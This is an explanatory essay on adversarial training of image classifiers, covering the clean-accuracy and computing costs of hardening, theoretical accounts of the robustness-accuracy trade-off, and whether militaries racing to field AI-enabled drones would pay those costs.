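# The accuracy and computing costs of adversarial training, and whether militaries would pay them

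## How adversarial training works, and why its price matters in an arms race

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, developers attack the model by altering its training data to cause mistakes, then train it to give the right answer anyway. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A model trained this way (a hardened model) makes far fewer mistakes under attack than one trained in the ordinary way (a standard model). However, it usually makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs, and it takes more computing power to train.

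These drawbacks matter for a disagreement about arms races in military AI. A race gives each state a reason to field systems quickly and skip whatever slows it down, including safety work. Robustness to attack might be an exception. An enemy will try to fool military AI, and a targeting system that a coat of paint can defeat is a bad weapon, so even a state that cares only about winning should want to fix it. On this view, states will make their systems robust without any treaty or regulator asking them to. The opposing argument is that if hardening a drone's vision model makes it miss more unpainted trucks and delays the next version, a commander in a hurry has a reason to skip the hardening. Some states are already in a hurry. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes Russia and Ukraine as competing to develop and deploy AI-enabled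 drones. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on quantities such as how much hardening reduces accuracy and how often the enemy tries to fool the model.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, often by a change people would not notice. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". The pattern changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the image with both labels.

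Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. The simplest kind of model multiplies every input number by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can push each input number slightly in whichever direction moves the sum towards a wrong answer. With n input numbers, weights of average size m and pushes of size ε, the sum moves by ε × m × n. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side contains about 150,000 numbers. If ε is 0.007 and the average weight is, say, 0.01, the sum moves by more than 10, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same strength does much less damage, because its pushes mostly cancel out. Deep networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same attack to work.

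Battlefield versions are cruder. In 2023 Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, US Central Command's first chief technology officer, said in 2024 that with the tyres there, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Russian trucks painted with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls, apparently to confuse the vision systems on Ukrainian drones. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys says the paint works by making a truck look unlike the images in the classifier's training data. He expects any one paint job to work only briefly, because Ukraine can retrain on thousands of pictures of painted trucks, after which Russia can change the pattern. This retraining resembles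 adversarial training, except that the enemy supplies the altered inputs.

It is uncertain how much protection the paint gives. Newdick notes that the stripes make a truck more conspicuous to people and may not affect infrared sensors. Kolesnyk, a Ukrainian officer, said in a UNITED24 Media report that the paint would not prevent strikes at all, though a combatant could be expected to say this in public whether or not it was true. Researchers have meanwhile begun to design camouflage by computer instead of improvising it. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents patterns designed to defeat object detectors while staying close to the colours and shapes of existing military camouflage. It does not claim that they would hide a real soldier or vehicle.

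### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the perturbation budget

A hardened classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack.

Robust accuracy means little without a limit on the attacker, since an attacker who could turn the whole picture grey would defeat any classifier. The largest change the attacker may make to an input is called the perturbation budget, written ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the budget is usually 8/255. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each pixel's value by up to 8, which means a pixel at 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. For ImageNet, a larger collection of more detailed photographs, the budget is usually 4/255.

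The accuracy gap is the hardened model's clean accuracy minus that of a comparable standard model. It is nearly always negative. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that hardened models' clean accuracy was on average 4 to 14 percentage points lower, depending on the benchmark, than that of standard models with the same architecture.

Researchers use a budget of 8/255 more because it is convenient than because it describes what an enemy would do. A tyre on an aircraft's wing changes the pixels it covers by far more than eight levels and doesn't change the others. High robust accuracy within the usual budget is therefore weak evidence that a model could recognise an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the right set of changes to defend against depends on the domain. Developers can train against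 patches, rotations or paint schemes, but they have to decide in advance which ones.

### The training objective, and one step of training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to make its average loss small. The loss is a measure of how wrong an answer is. In adversarial training, developers minimise the average of the *worst* loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

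$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image drawn from the data 𝒟, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss. The inner part (max) is the attacker's problem of finding the change, no larger than ε on any pixel, that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part (min) is the developer's problem of choosing the weights that make this worst loss, averaged over all images, as small as possible.

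Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds up a damaging change in small steps. If α is the step size and Π the operation that brings an image back inside the budget, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, one round of training goes like this:

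1. Take a training image, for instance a truck, with its correct label. Shift every pixel by a random amount within the budget, here at most eight levels up or down.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction for each pixel that would increase the loss. Move every pixel two levels in that direction.
3. Project the result back into the budget: if a pixel is now more than eight levels from its original value, return it to the limit.
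4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been k steps in all. Here k is seven.
5. Update the weights so as to lower the loss on the altered image, keeping the label "truck".

If a pixel's original value is 120, its random start is 117, and brightening it always increases the loss, five steps take it to 127. The sixth would take it to 129, which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 128. The seventh step ends there as well. The same procedure moves every other pixel in whichever direction increases the loss most. Each step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, and these passes are the main source of the extra computation.

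Each update to the weights treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst change itself depends on the weights. By Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, the gradient at the worst-case input is still a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss if certain smoothness conditions hold. Real networks do not meet those conditions exactly, but Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway and observed that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

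They also checked whether PGD was missing changes that would raise the network's loss much more. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of test images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that resists PGD would also resist any attack that relies only on gradients.

### How the cost came to light

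Adversarial training is older than the min-max formulation, and its first practical form did not seem to reduce accuracy. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a fast attack that takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, and they trained a network on an equal mix of clean and attacked images of handwritten digits. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and then to about 0.78% after they enlarged the network and changed the rule for when to stop training. If this pattern had held in general, a hardened model would be the better choice whether or not an enemy attacked it.

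This did not hold for photographs. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained against the one-step attack, with pixel changes of up to eight levels, did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. The networks had learned to handle only the narrow set of altered images that the one-step attack produces. Training against PGD itself worked much better but required a larger network. It also lowered a large network's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%, which is 790 more errors on 10,000 test images. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy was 45.8%.

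### Why researchers needed a fixed test

Robust accuracy always refers to a particular attack, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. The same hardened network got 56.1% of the images right under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under the 20-step attack. Any robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit, because an attack can miss a damaging change that exists.

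During the 2010s, researchers announced many defences that others then broke with better attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD, the usual test. PGD stalls if the tester chooses a poor step size. It can also stall when a network is almost certain of its answer, because the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model. They divided its output scores by a constant, which does not change any of its decisions, and the same attack became much more effective, showing that the model's apparent robustness had come partly from the scale of its outputs.

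Their remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so vanishing gradients do not affect it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

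Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10%. These results are a reason to distrust older claims of robustness with little extra computing or loss of accuracy, since the tests behind them may have been too weak to show that the defence did not work.

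AutoAttack is still the standard test, and Bunzel uses it to measure the robust accuracy of all 186 models in the comparison. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic checks that each attack has run to completion, and the variety of its attacks. Croce and Hein themselves proposed it only as a minimum test for new defences. This matters for military use because an enemy isn't limited to AutoAttack's four attacks and can design one for a particular model.

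### Complementarity, safety tax and the rest of safety

One possible answer to the dispute is safety–capability complementarity, where making a system safer also makes it perform better at its task. The other is a safety tax, which is the performance, money or time that someone gives up to make a system safer. Models of arms races include this distinction formally, and the 2017 CIFAR-10 network shows why it is hard to settle in general. The hardened network performs better than an ordinary one if an enemy alters all the images, but if nobody alters them, it makes 790 extra errors in every 10,000 with no benefit to its owner, which is a tax. Whether robustness adds to fighting power thus depends partly on the opponent's behaviour, which the buyer has to guess in advance.

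The opponent's behaviour is not well documented. *SABER*, a programme of the US military's research agency, DARPA, aims to build a team that attacks battlefield AI to assess it. According to the programme's page, researchers have mostly tested such attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, so the operational security risks "remain largely unknown". Tyres and striped trucks show that at least one army thinks such attacks are worth trying, but they don't show how often the attacks succeed.

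DARPA also distinguishes deliberate manipulation from natural degradation, the loss of performance when field conditions differ from the training data. Adversarial training addresses only deliberate manipulation, and only the changes that developers trained against. A hardened detector can still fail in fog or in an unfamiliar city. Hardening also does not determine whether operators can stop a system in time or whether two automated forces might escalate a crisis that neither government wanted.

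Some of these failures are shared risks, meaning that one state's technology endangers rivals and third parties as well as the state itself. Hardening a detector can create such a risk. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a copy of a France 24 story, the analyst Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may start to flag things that merely look similar, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. The army using the detector would waste a munition, and the people in the vehicle might die. A state that wants robustness purely for its own advantage has a reason to avoid wasting munitions but a much weaker reason to avoid killing those civilians.

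## Why robustness and accuracy can conflict in theory

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues hardened in 2017 made 790 more errors per 10,000 clean images than a standard one, and researchers disagree about whether a better method could have avoided them. One explanation is that the conflict comes from the data, because some of the patterns that make a photograph easy to classify are also easy for an attacker to reverse, and a hardened model has to do without them. Another is that a classifier that is both accurate and robust on ordinary photographs is possible, but developers have lacked the data, models or methods to find it.

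A buyer can hope to gain robustness without losing accuracy only if the conflict between them is avoidable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that it is. They add that if the conflict were unavoidable, the designers of systems that are rarely attacked, such as self-driving cars, might give up robustness altogether.

### A task in which the conflict is certain

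Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier must predict it from d + 1 numbers. One, the reliable feature, equals the label with probability p, say 95%. The other d are weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

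Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 3/√d, which is 0.03. A classifier that used a single weak feature would be right only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, while the mean stays 0.03 on the correct side of zero. The average has the wrong sign only when the noise moves it more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses the reliable feature.

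An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. Averaging the weak features then gives the wrong label about 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 has almost no effect on the reliable feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature gets 95% of inputs right with or without the attack.

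Tsipras and colleagues proved that combining the two kinds of feature in some cleverer way doesn't help much. If a classifier's clean error is at most δ, and the attacker's budget is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the limit is 0.95/0.05 × 1%, or 19%. Counting inputs shows why. Among 10,000 clean inputs, the reliable feature is wrong in about 500. A classifier with 1% clean error makes at most 100 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features in at least 400 of those 500 cases. An attacker can reverse the weak features in the 9,500 inputs whose reliable feature is correct. Each of these inputs then looks just like one of the 500, since the reliable feature points one way and the weak ones point the other. The classifier will still follow the weak features at least 80% of the time, and they are now wrong, so it gets at most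 20% of 95% right, which is 19%.

In this task, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy can also have 95% robust accuracy, but the maximum robust accuracy drops to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 19% at 99%. More training data would not change these limits, because they apply to every possible classifier, including one built with exact knowledge of the data distribution.

The training method still determines which end of the range a developer gets. Tsipras and colleagues showed that ordinary training of a simple linear classifier on this task produces clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, whereas training on the worst-case loss produces 95% for both. Hardening therefore lowers clean accuracy by nearly five points on this artificial task, and the loss is unavoidable. The theorem does not establish that photographs resemble the task's artificial data.

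### Non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether photographs contain anything like the weak features. They define a feature as any quantity a model can compute from an image x, such as how furry it looks. A feature f is useful if it correlates with the label y, meaning the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robust if the correlation stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging change within the budget. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but the attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

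Their main experiment trains a model on images whose labels look wrong to any person:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, for instance a dog, and choose a target class at random, for instance "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly so that a standard model classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like the same dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat" and put it in a new training set.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new model on the result in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

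The new model scored 63.3%. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, it would have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. The alterations evidently carried information about real cats that people cannot see. A model trained on the original images scored 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, the two models' scores were 87.9% and 96.6%.

A possible flaw is that the alterations also changed the visible features a little, and the model could have learned from those. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh that found only a small amount of accuracy from this leakage. They also ran a version that counteracts it by choosing the target class with a fixed rule. For example, every dog is relabeled as a cat, and every cat as some other animal. A model that learned from visible features would then call dogs cats and do badly on the test. The new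 model still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

The complementary experiment removed non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues adjusted unrelated images until a hardened model's last internal layer produced the same values for them as for the original training images. They then trained a new model on the adjusted images without adversarial training. It had good clean accuracy and considerable robust accuracy on the normal test set. When they used a standard model to guide the adjustments, the resulting model was accurate but had almost no robustness.

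Together these results give a plausible account of the accuracy gap. A standard model uses every pattern that helps, including patterns that an attacker can reverse. Adversarial training stops it from using those patterns, so the model loses the correct answers that depended on them. The account also explains why an attack designed on one model often works on another, since models trained separately on similar data tend to learn similar non-robust features. An enemy may therefore be able to attack a model without obtaining a copy.

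Non-robust features may not be the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit these features, and that a new model cannot learn to classify real images from them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether non-robust features are useful in their own right, since the experiments extracted them from models trained on labelled images. They might be shortcuts specific to that kind of training. If so, a model trained differently could do without them with less loss of accuracy.

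Evidence that models use non-robust features does not prove that they need them to be accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe a setting where non-robust features exist and many classifiers are perfectly accurate. Ordinary training finds a fragile one, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly robust, with no loss of accuracy.

### Boundary error and the TRADES loss

A classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may get the input wrong even before the attack, or it may get the clean input right but have it so close to a decision boundary, the border between two classes, that a change within the budget carries it across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the shares of inputs that fail in these ways the natural error and the boundary error. Every failure under attack belongs to exactly one of them,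 so

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The hardened network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7%. Its robust error under 20 steps of PGD was 54.2%, which leaves a boundary error of 41.5%. Most of its failures under attack were therefore on images that it classified correctly when they were unaltered.

Moving the decision boundary away from the data can reduce the boundary error, but it may also put some clean inputs on the wrong side. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example, in which each input is a number between 0 and 1 and the true class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can push any input across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has no boundary, so its robust error is the same as its natural error,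 50%.

They designed a training method, TRADES, that lets the developer choose a compromise. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x),\,y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x),\,f(x'))\right]$$

where f(x) is the model's output for a clean image x, y is the correct label and x′ is an altered version of the image. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the output for the clean image and the output for the altered version that changes it most, whether or not the clean answer was right. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second term counts. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues has no such weight, because it uses only the altered image and the correct label.

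Zhang and colleagues trained a medium-sized network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 with different weights and tested it with 20 steps of PGD:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by a further 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. A developer who expects few attacks would have good reason to keep the weight low.

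On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the same method lowered clean accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.2% over the whole range of weights, while robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because digits are an easier task. The decomposition alone does not imply a conflict, because it only divides up the errors of a given classifier, and a classifier with few errors of either kind may still exist.

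### Exact results for simple models

For some simple models mathematicians have calculated the best possible combinations of accuracy and robustness. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, studied a model that predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker may move the input by a total distance ε, the prediction can shift by ε‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the list of weights taken as a vector. When the model's error on the clean input is r, the worst error under attack is

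$$|r| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|$$

Smaller weights reduce the second part, but weights smaller than the true ones make predictions for clean inputs worse. Javanmard and colleagues derived the curve of best achievable compromises and showed that each point on it corresponds to the true weights shrunk by some factor. No algorithm can do better than these compromises, however much data and computing power it has.

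They also found that the effect of adversarial training on clean inputs depends on the amount of data. When there are fewer training examples than weights, it improves clean predictions by discouraging the model from fitting noise, but with plentiful data it makes them worse. Tsipras and colleagues observed something similar with real images, most clearly on handwritten digits. Hardened models had higher clean accuracy than standard ones when there were few training images, and lower accuracy when there were many.

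*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies classes whose inputs follow normal distributions, again with a limit on the total distance that the attacker may move an input. With two equally common classes, the classifier that makes the fewest errors on clean inputs also makes the fewest under attack. When one class is more common, no classifier is best at both, regardless of the training method or the amount of data.

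A small calculation on their model shows that the loss of accuracy falls on the rarer class. Each input is a single number. Nine inputs in ten belong to a common class centred on +1, and the rest belong to a rare class centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate rule for clean inputs assigns everything below about −1.1 to the rare class, and it recognises 46% of the rare inputs. If an attacker can shift any input by 0.5, the classes are in effect closer together. Guessing the common class more often then gives better accuracy under attack, and the best threshold moves to about −2.2. With that threshold, the classifier recognises only 12% of the rare inputs when nobody attacks.

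The total clean error in this example rises only from 7.0% to 8.9%, but if the rare class is enemy vehicles and the common class is everything else in view, the hardened classifier misses seven in every eight of those vehicles. With three classes the result can be more extreme. In an example from Dobriban and colleagues, the classes make up 35%, 30% and 35% of inputs, and the 30% class lies between the other two. A classifier that never predicts the middle class does better under attack than the one that is most accurate on clean inputs.

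Both papers rely on convenient distributions. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, gives a bound that needs almost no assumptions about the data. Write R(f) for a predictor's average loss on clean inputs, R_ε(f) for its average loss under attack, and L_ε(f) for its sharpness, which is the average squared change in output that an attacker can cause within the budget. For two common loss functions,

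$$R(f) + R_\varepsilon(f) \ge \tfrac{1}{6}\,L_\varepsilon(f)$$

A very sharp predictor cannot have a low loss both with and without an attack. So if every nearly optimal predictor for a task is sharp, robustness must reduce accuracy, but if some nearly optimal predictor is smooth, the bound implies no conflict. When the loss simply counts errors, the corresponding bound adds nothing to the decomposition of Zhang and colleagues, which already implies that the robust error is at least the share of inputs that an attack can move across a decision boundary. Bahmani also warns against generalising from models in which a simple linear predictor is nearly optimal, and that warning applies to most of the exact results.

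The conflict need not affect all features equally, even in a linear model. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) divides the features into blocks that differ in how useful they are and how easily an attacker can exploit them. It then derives the exact clean and robust errors for very large inputs and training sets. A developer can defend against attacks in some directions without losing accuracy, but defending against others involves a trade-off, so the accuracy lost depends partly on where the attacker's changes fall.

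### The distance between classes

All of these impossibility results apply only when classes overlap or lie within the attacker's reach of each other. To check whether real images meet this condition, Yang and colleagues found the nearest training image from a different class for every CIFAR-10 training image, measuring distance by the pixel value that differs most. The smallest distance was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54 of the 255 brightness levels. Attackers are usually limited to changing each pixel value by 8 levels, so altering both images to look more alike would shrink the distance by only 16 levels, and no single altered image could have come from both.

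The other collections gave similar results. The smallest distance between classes was 0.737 on MNIST, where the budget was 0.1, and 0.180 on Restricted ImageNet, where it was 0.005. On SVHN, a collection of street numbers, the distance was 0.094 and the budget 0.031, after Yang and colleagues excluded three faulty examples out of 73,257. In every case the classes were at least about three times the budget apart, and twice the budget is enough for a classifier that is both accurate and robust to exist.

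From this separation they proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. The classifier measures an input's distance to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. If classes are at least 2r apart, a clean image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from any other, so it is classified correctly. An attacker who moves the image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the classification stays correct.

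Yang and colleagues used the result to answer Tsipras and colleagues. In the artificial task, the classes overlap because the noise in the weak features has no upper limit. The theorem also requires a budget at least as large as the distance between the class averages of each weak feature. Yang and colleagues argue that photographs in the standard collections have neither property, so robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict in classifying them.

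This reply refutes the claim that accuracy and robustness are incompatible on these collections, but it is weaker against the claim about non-robust features. Yang and colleagues measured distances only between sampled images, so two very similar images from different classes might exist outside the samples. They accept this but answer that such pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. A larger problem is that their classifier needs the distance to every *possible* image of a truck. A developer has only the truck images in the training set, and the proof doesn't show how to work out the distance to the others.

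Tsipras and colleagues had already considered this possibility. Even if a perfect classifier exists, they wrote, current models may get part of their accuracy from non-robust features and would lose it when hardening removes those features. They also questioned the common argument that human vision proves such classifiers exist, because people score below the best models on some benchmarks. Models may do better there because they use patterns that people ignore.

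Pang and colleagues instead fault the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same answer everywhere within the budget, even where the correct answer changes. In the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, moving an input by ε can carry it into the next stripe, where its true class is different, and a classifier that correctly reports the new class is counted as having failed. Part of the conflict in that example therefore comes from the scoring. The objection is weaker for the standard image collections, because the distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that a change of eight levels seldom moves a photograph into another class.

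### Too little data

Yang and colleagues' own measurements suggest that poor generalization from training images to new ones is what stops developers from finding an accurate and robust classifier, if one exists. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly and 83.5% of clean test images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, its accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. The network therefore had ample capacity to be accurate and robust on the images it had trained on. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy but did not remove it.

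Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had noticed the same pattern and proved that it can be unavoidable when data are scarce. In their model each input consists of d numbers, and the two classes have opposite averages blurred by a great deal of noise. They set the noise so that a single labelled example is enough to reach 99% clean accuracy. To reach 99% robust accuracy against a budget ε, the number of examples has to be roughly

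$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

up to constants and a factor that grows with the logarithm of d. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, so a cleverer method cannot get round it.

The extra data are needed because one example gives a very poor estimate of each class's centre. On a clean input, the errors in different coordinates mostly cancel, but an attacker can make them add up by shifting every coordinate in the direction that counts towards the wrong class under the faulty estimate. Averaging over more examples shrinks the errors. For a colour photograph 224 pixels on a side, √d is about 390, so if the limit on the attacker's changes stays fixed, the data requirement could be hundreds of times larger.

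Schmidt and colleagues also found that the penalty depends heavily on the kind of data. In a variant where every number is either +1 or −1, a classifier can first round each altered number back to the nearer of the two values, which undoes the attack and removes the need for extra data. MNIST images are close to this case because they are almost entirely black and white. That probably explains why TRADES reduced accuracy so little on MNIST, and is a reason not to expect the same with photographs.

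A shortage of data can also lower *clean* accuracy, even when every altered training example has the correct label. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* with a three-weight linear model. Suppose the true values of the first two weights are 1 and 0, and the original training data contain no information about either. A common rule, choosing the smallest weights that fit the data, sets both to 0. The second weight is then correct and the first is too low by 1.

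If we now add a training example whose correct label implies that the two weights sum to 1, the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5. If the second input varies much more than the first, predictions get worse overall. With a variance of 1 for the first input and 10 for the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. This happens even though the label is correct, because the example doesn't provide enough information to determine both weights.

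In this account, more data should close the accuracy gap. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled training images. The earlier *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports the same trend in a one-dimensional problem whose true function is a staircase. For linear regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training, a method that adds unlabelled examples, eliminates the loss of clean accuracy.

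This seems to conflict with the result of Javanmard and colleagues, where hardening does more harm to clean predictions as data become plentiful. The results differ because Raghunathan and colleagues assume that the true function makes no errors, with or without an attack, so the trade-off disappears once there is enough data to learn it. Javanmard and colleagues assume a true function that is itself vulnerable, with weights large enough for an attacker to exploit. Whether more data would help with photographs therefore depends on whether a perfect robust classifier exists for them. The distances between classes suggest that one does, at least for the standard collections.

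### Too simple a model

Another possible obstacle is that the model is too simple to represent the robust classifier. Nakkiran described a classification problem in which every linear classifier satisfies an inequality that Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, restate as

$$(\text{robust error}) + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

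for some positive γ. As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error has to approach 100%. Nakkiran's conclusion was that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that a richer class of models could have both. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains the behaviour of deep networks, which are flexible enough to fit even randomly labelled images perfectly.

Bubeck and Sellke argue that a network needs far more parameters to fit its data smoothly than just to fit it. In a smooth fit, small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) describes the same relationship, in which smoother models need more parameters. On this view, a network can be large enough to classify its training images but much too small to do so robustly.

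Morris and colleagues study the opposite extreme, where the classifier can take any shape. They bound the distance between the decision boundaries of the most robust classifier and the most accurate one. If the most accurate boundary may have corners, the distance is at most a constant times √ε. If it is smooth, the distance is at most a constant times ε, so halving the budget halves the bound. These rates are the best possible, and they apply to two-class problems in which the classes may overlap.

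An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was nearly useless for images because it grew as ε to the power 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so a budget ε of 0.01 gives a value of 0.9985, hardly smaller than the value of 1 for a budget of 1. The exponents in the new bound don't depend on the number of dimensions, which is good evidence against the view that robustness must badly distort even the most flexible classifier.

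The theorem is weaker evidence about practice. The constant in its bound can grow with the number of dimensions, and even a small shift in the boundary can cause many errors if many inputs lie close to it. Its guarantee for finite training sets requires at least about ε to the power −1.5d examples, which for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget is a number with more than 6,000 digits. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows, so the true requirement is surely much smaller, but the theorem does not establish by how much.

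### Existence and the cost of learning

Prach and Lampert's *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) combines most of these arguments in one construction. Each input has d numbers. All but the last are +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed but unknown rule determines the label from them. The last number is tiny, and its sign always matches the label. A standard model can therefore label every input correctly using only the last number. A robust classifier also exists, because the rule uses only the ±1 numbers, which are too large for an attacker to flip within the budget.

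To *learn* the robust classifier, however, a developer has to discover the rule, and the label for one combination of numbers gives no information about the label for any other. For a developer with a million training examples, Prach and Lampert's construction uses 27 numbers per input. The label depends on 26 of them, so there are about 67 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.5% of them. The developer can only guess the rest, so average robust accuracy is below 51% whatever the algorithm, while clean accuracy is 100%.

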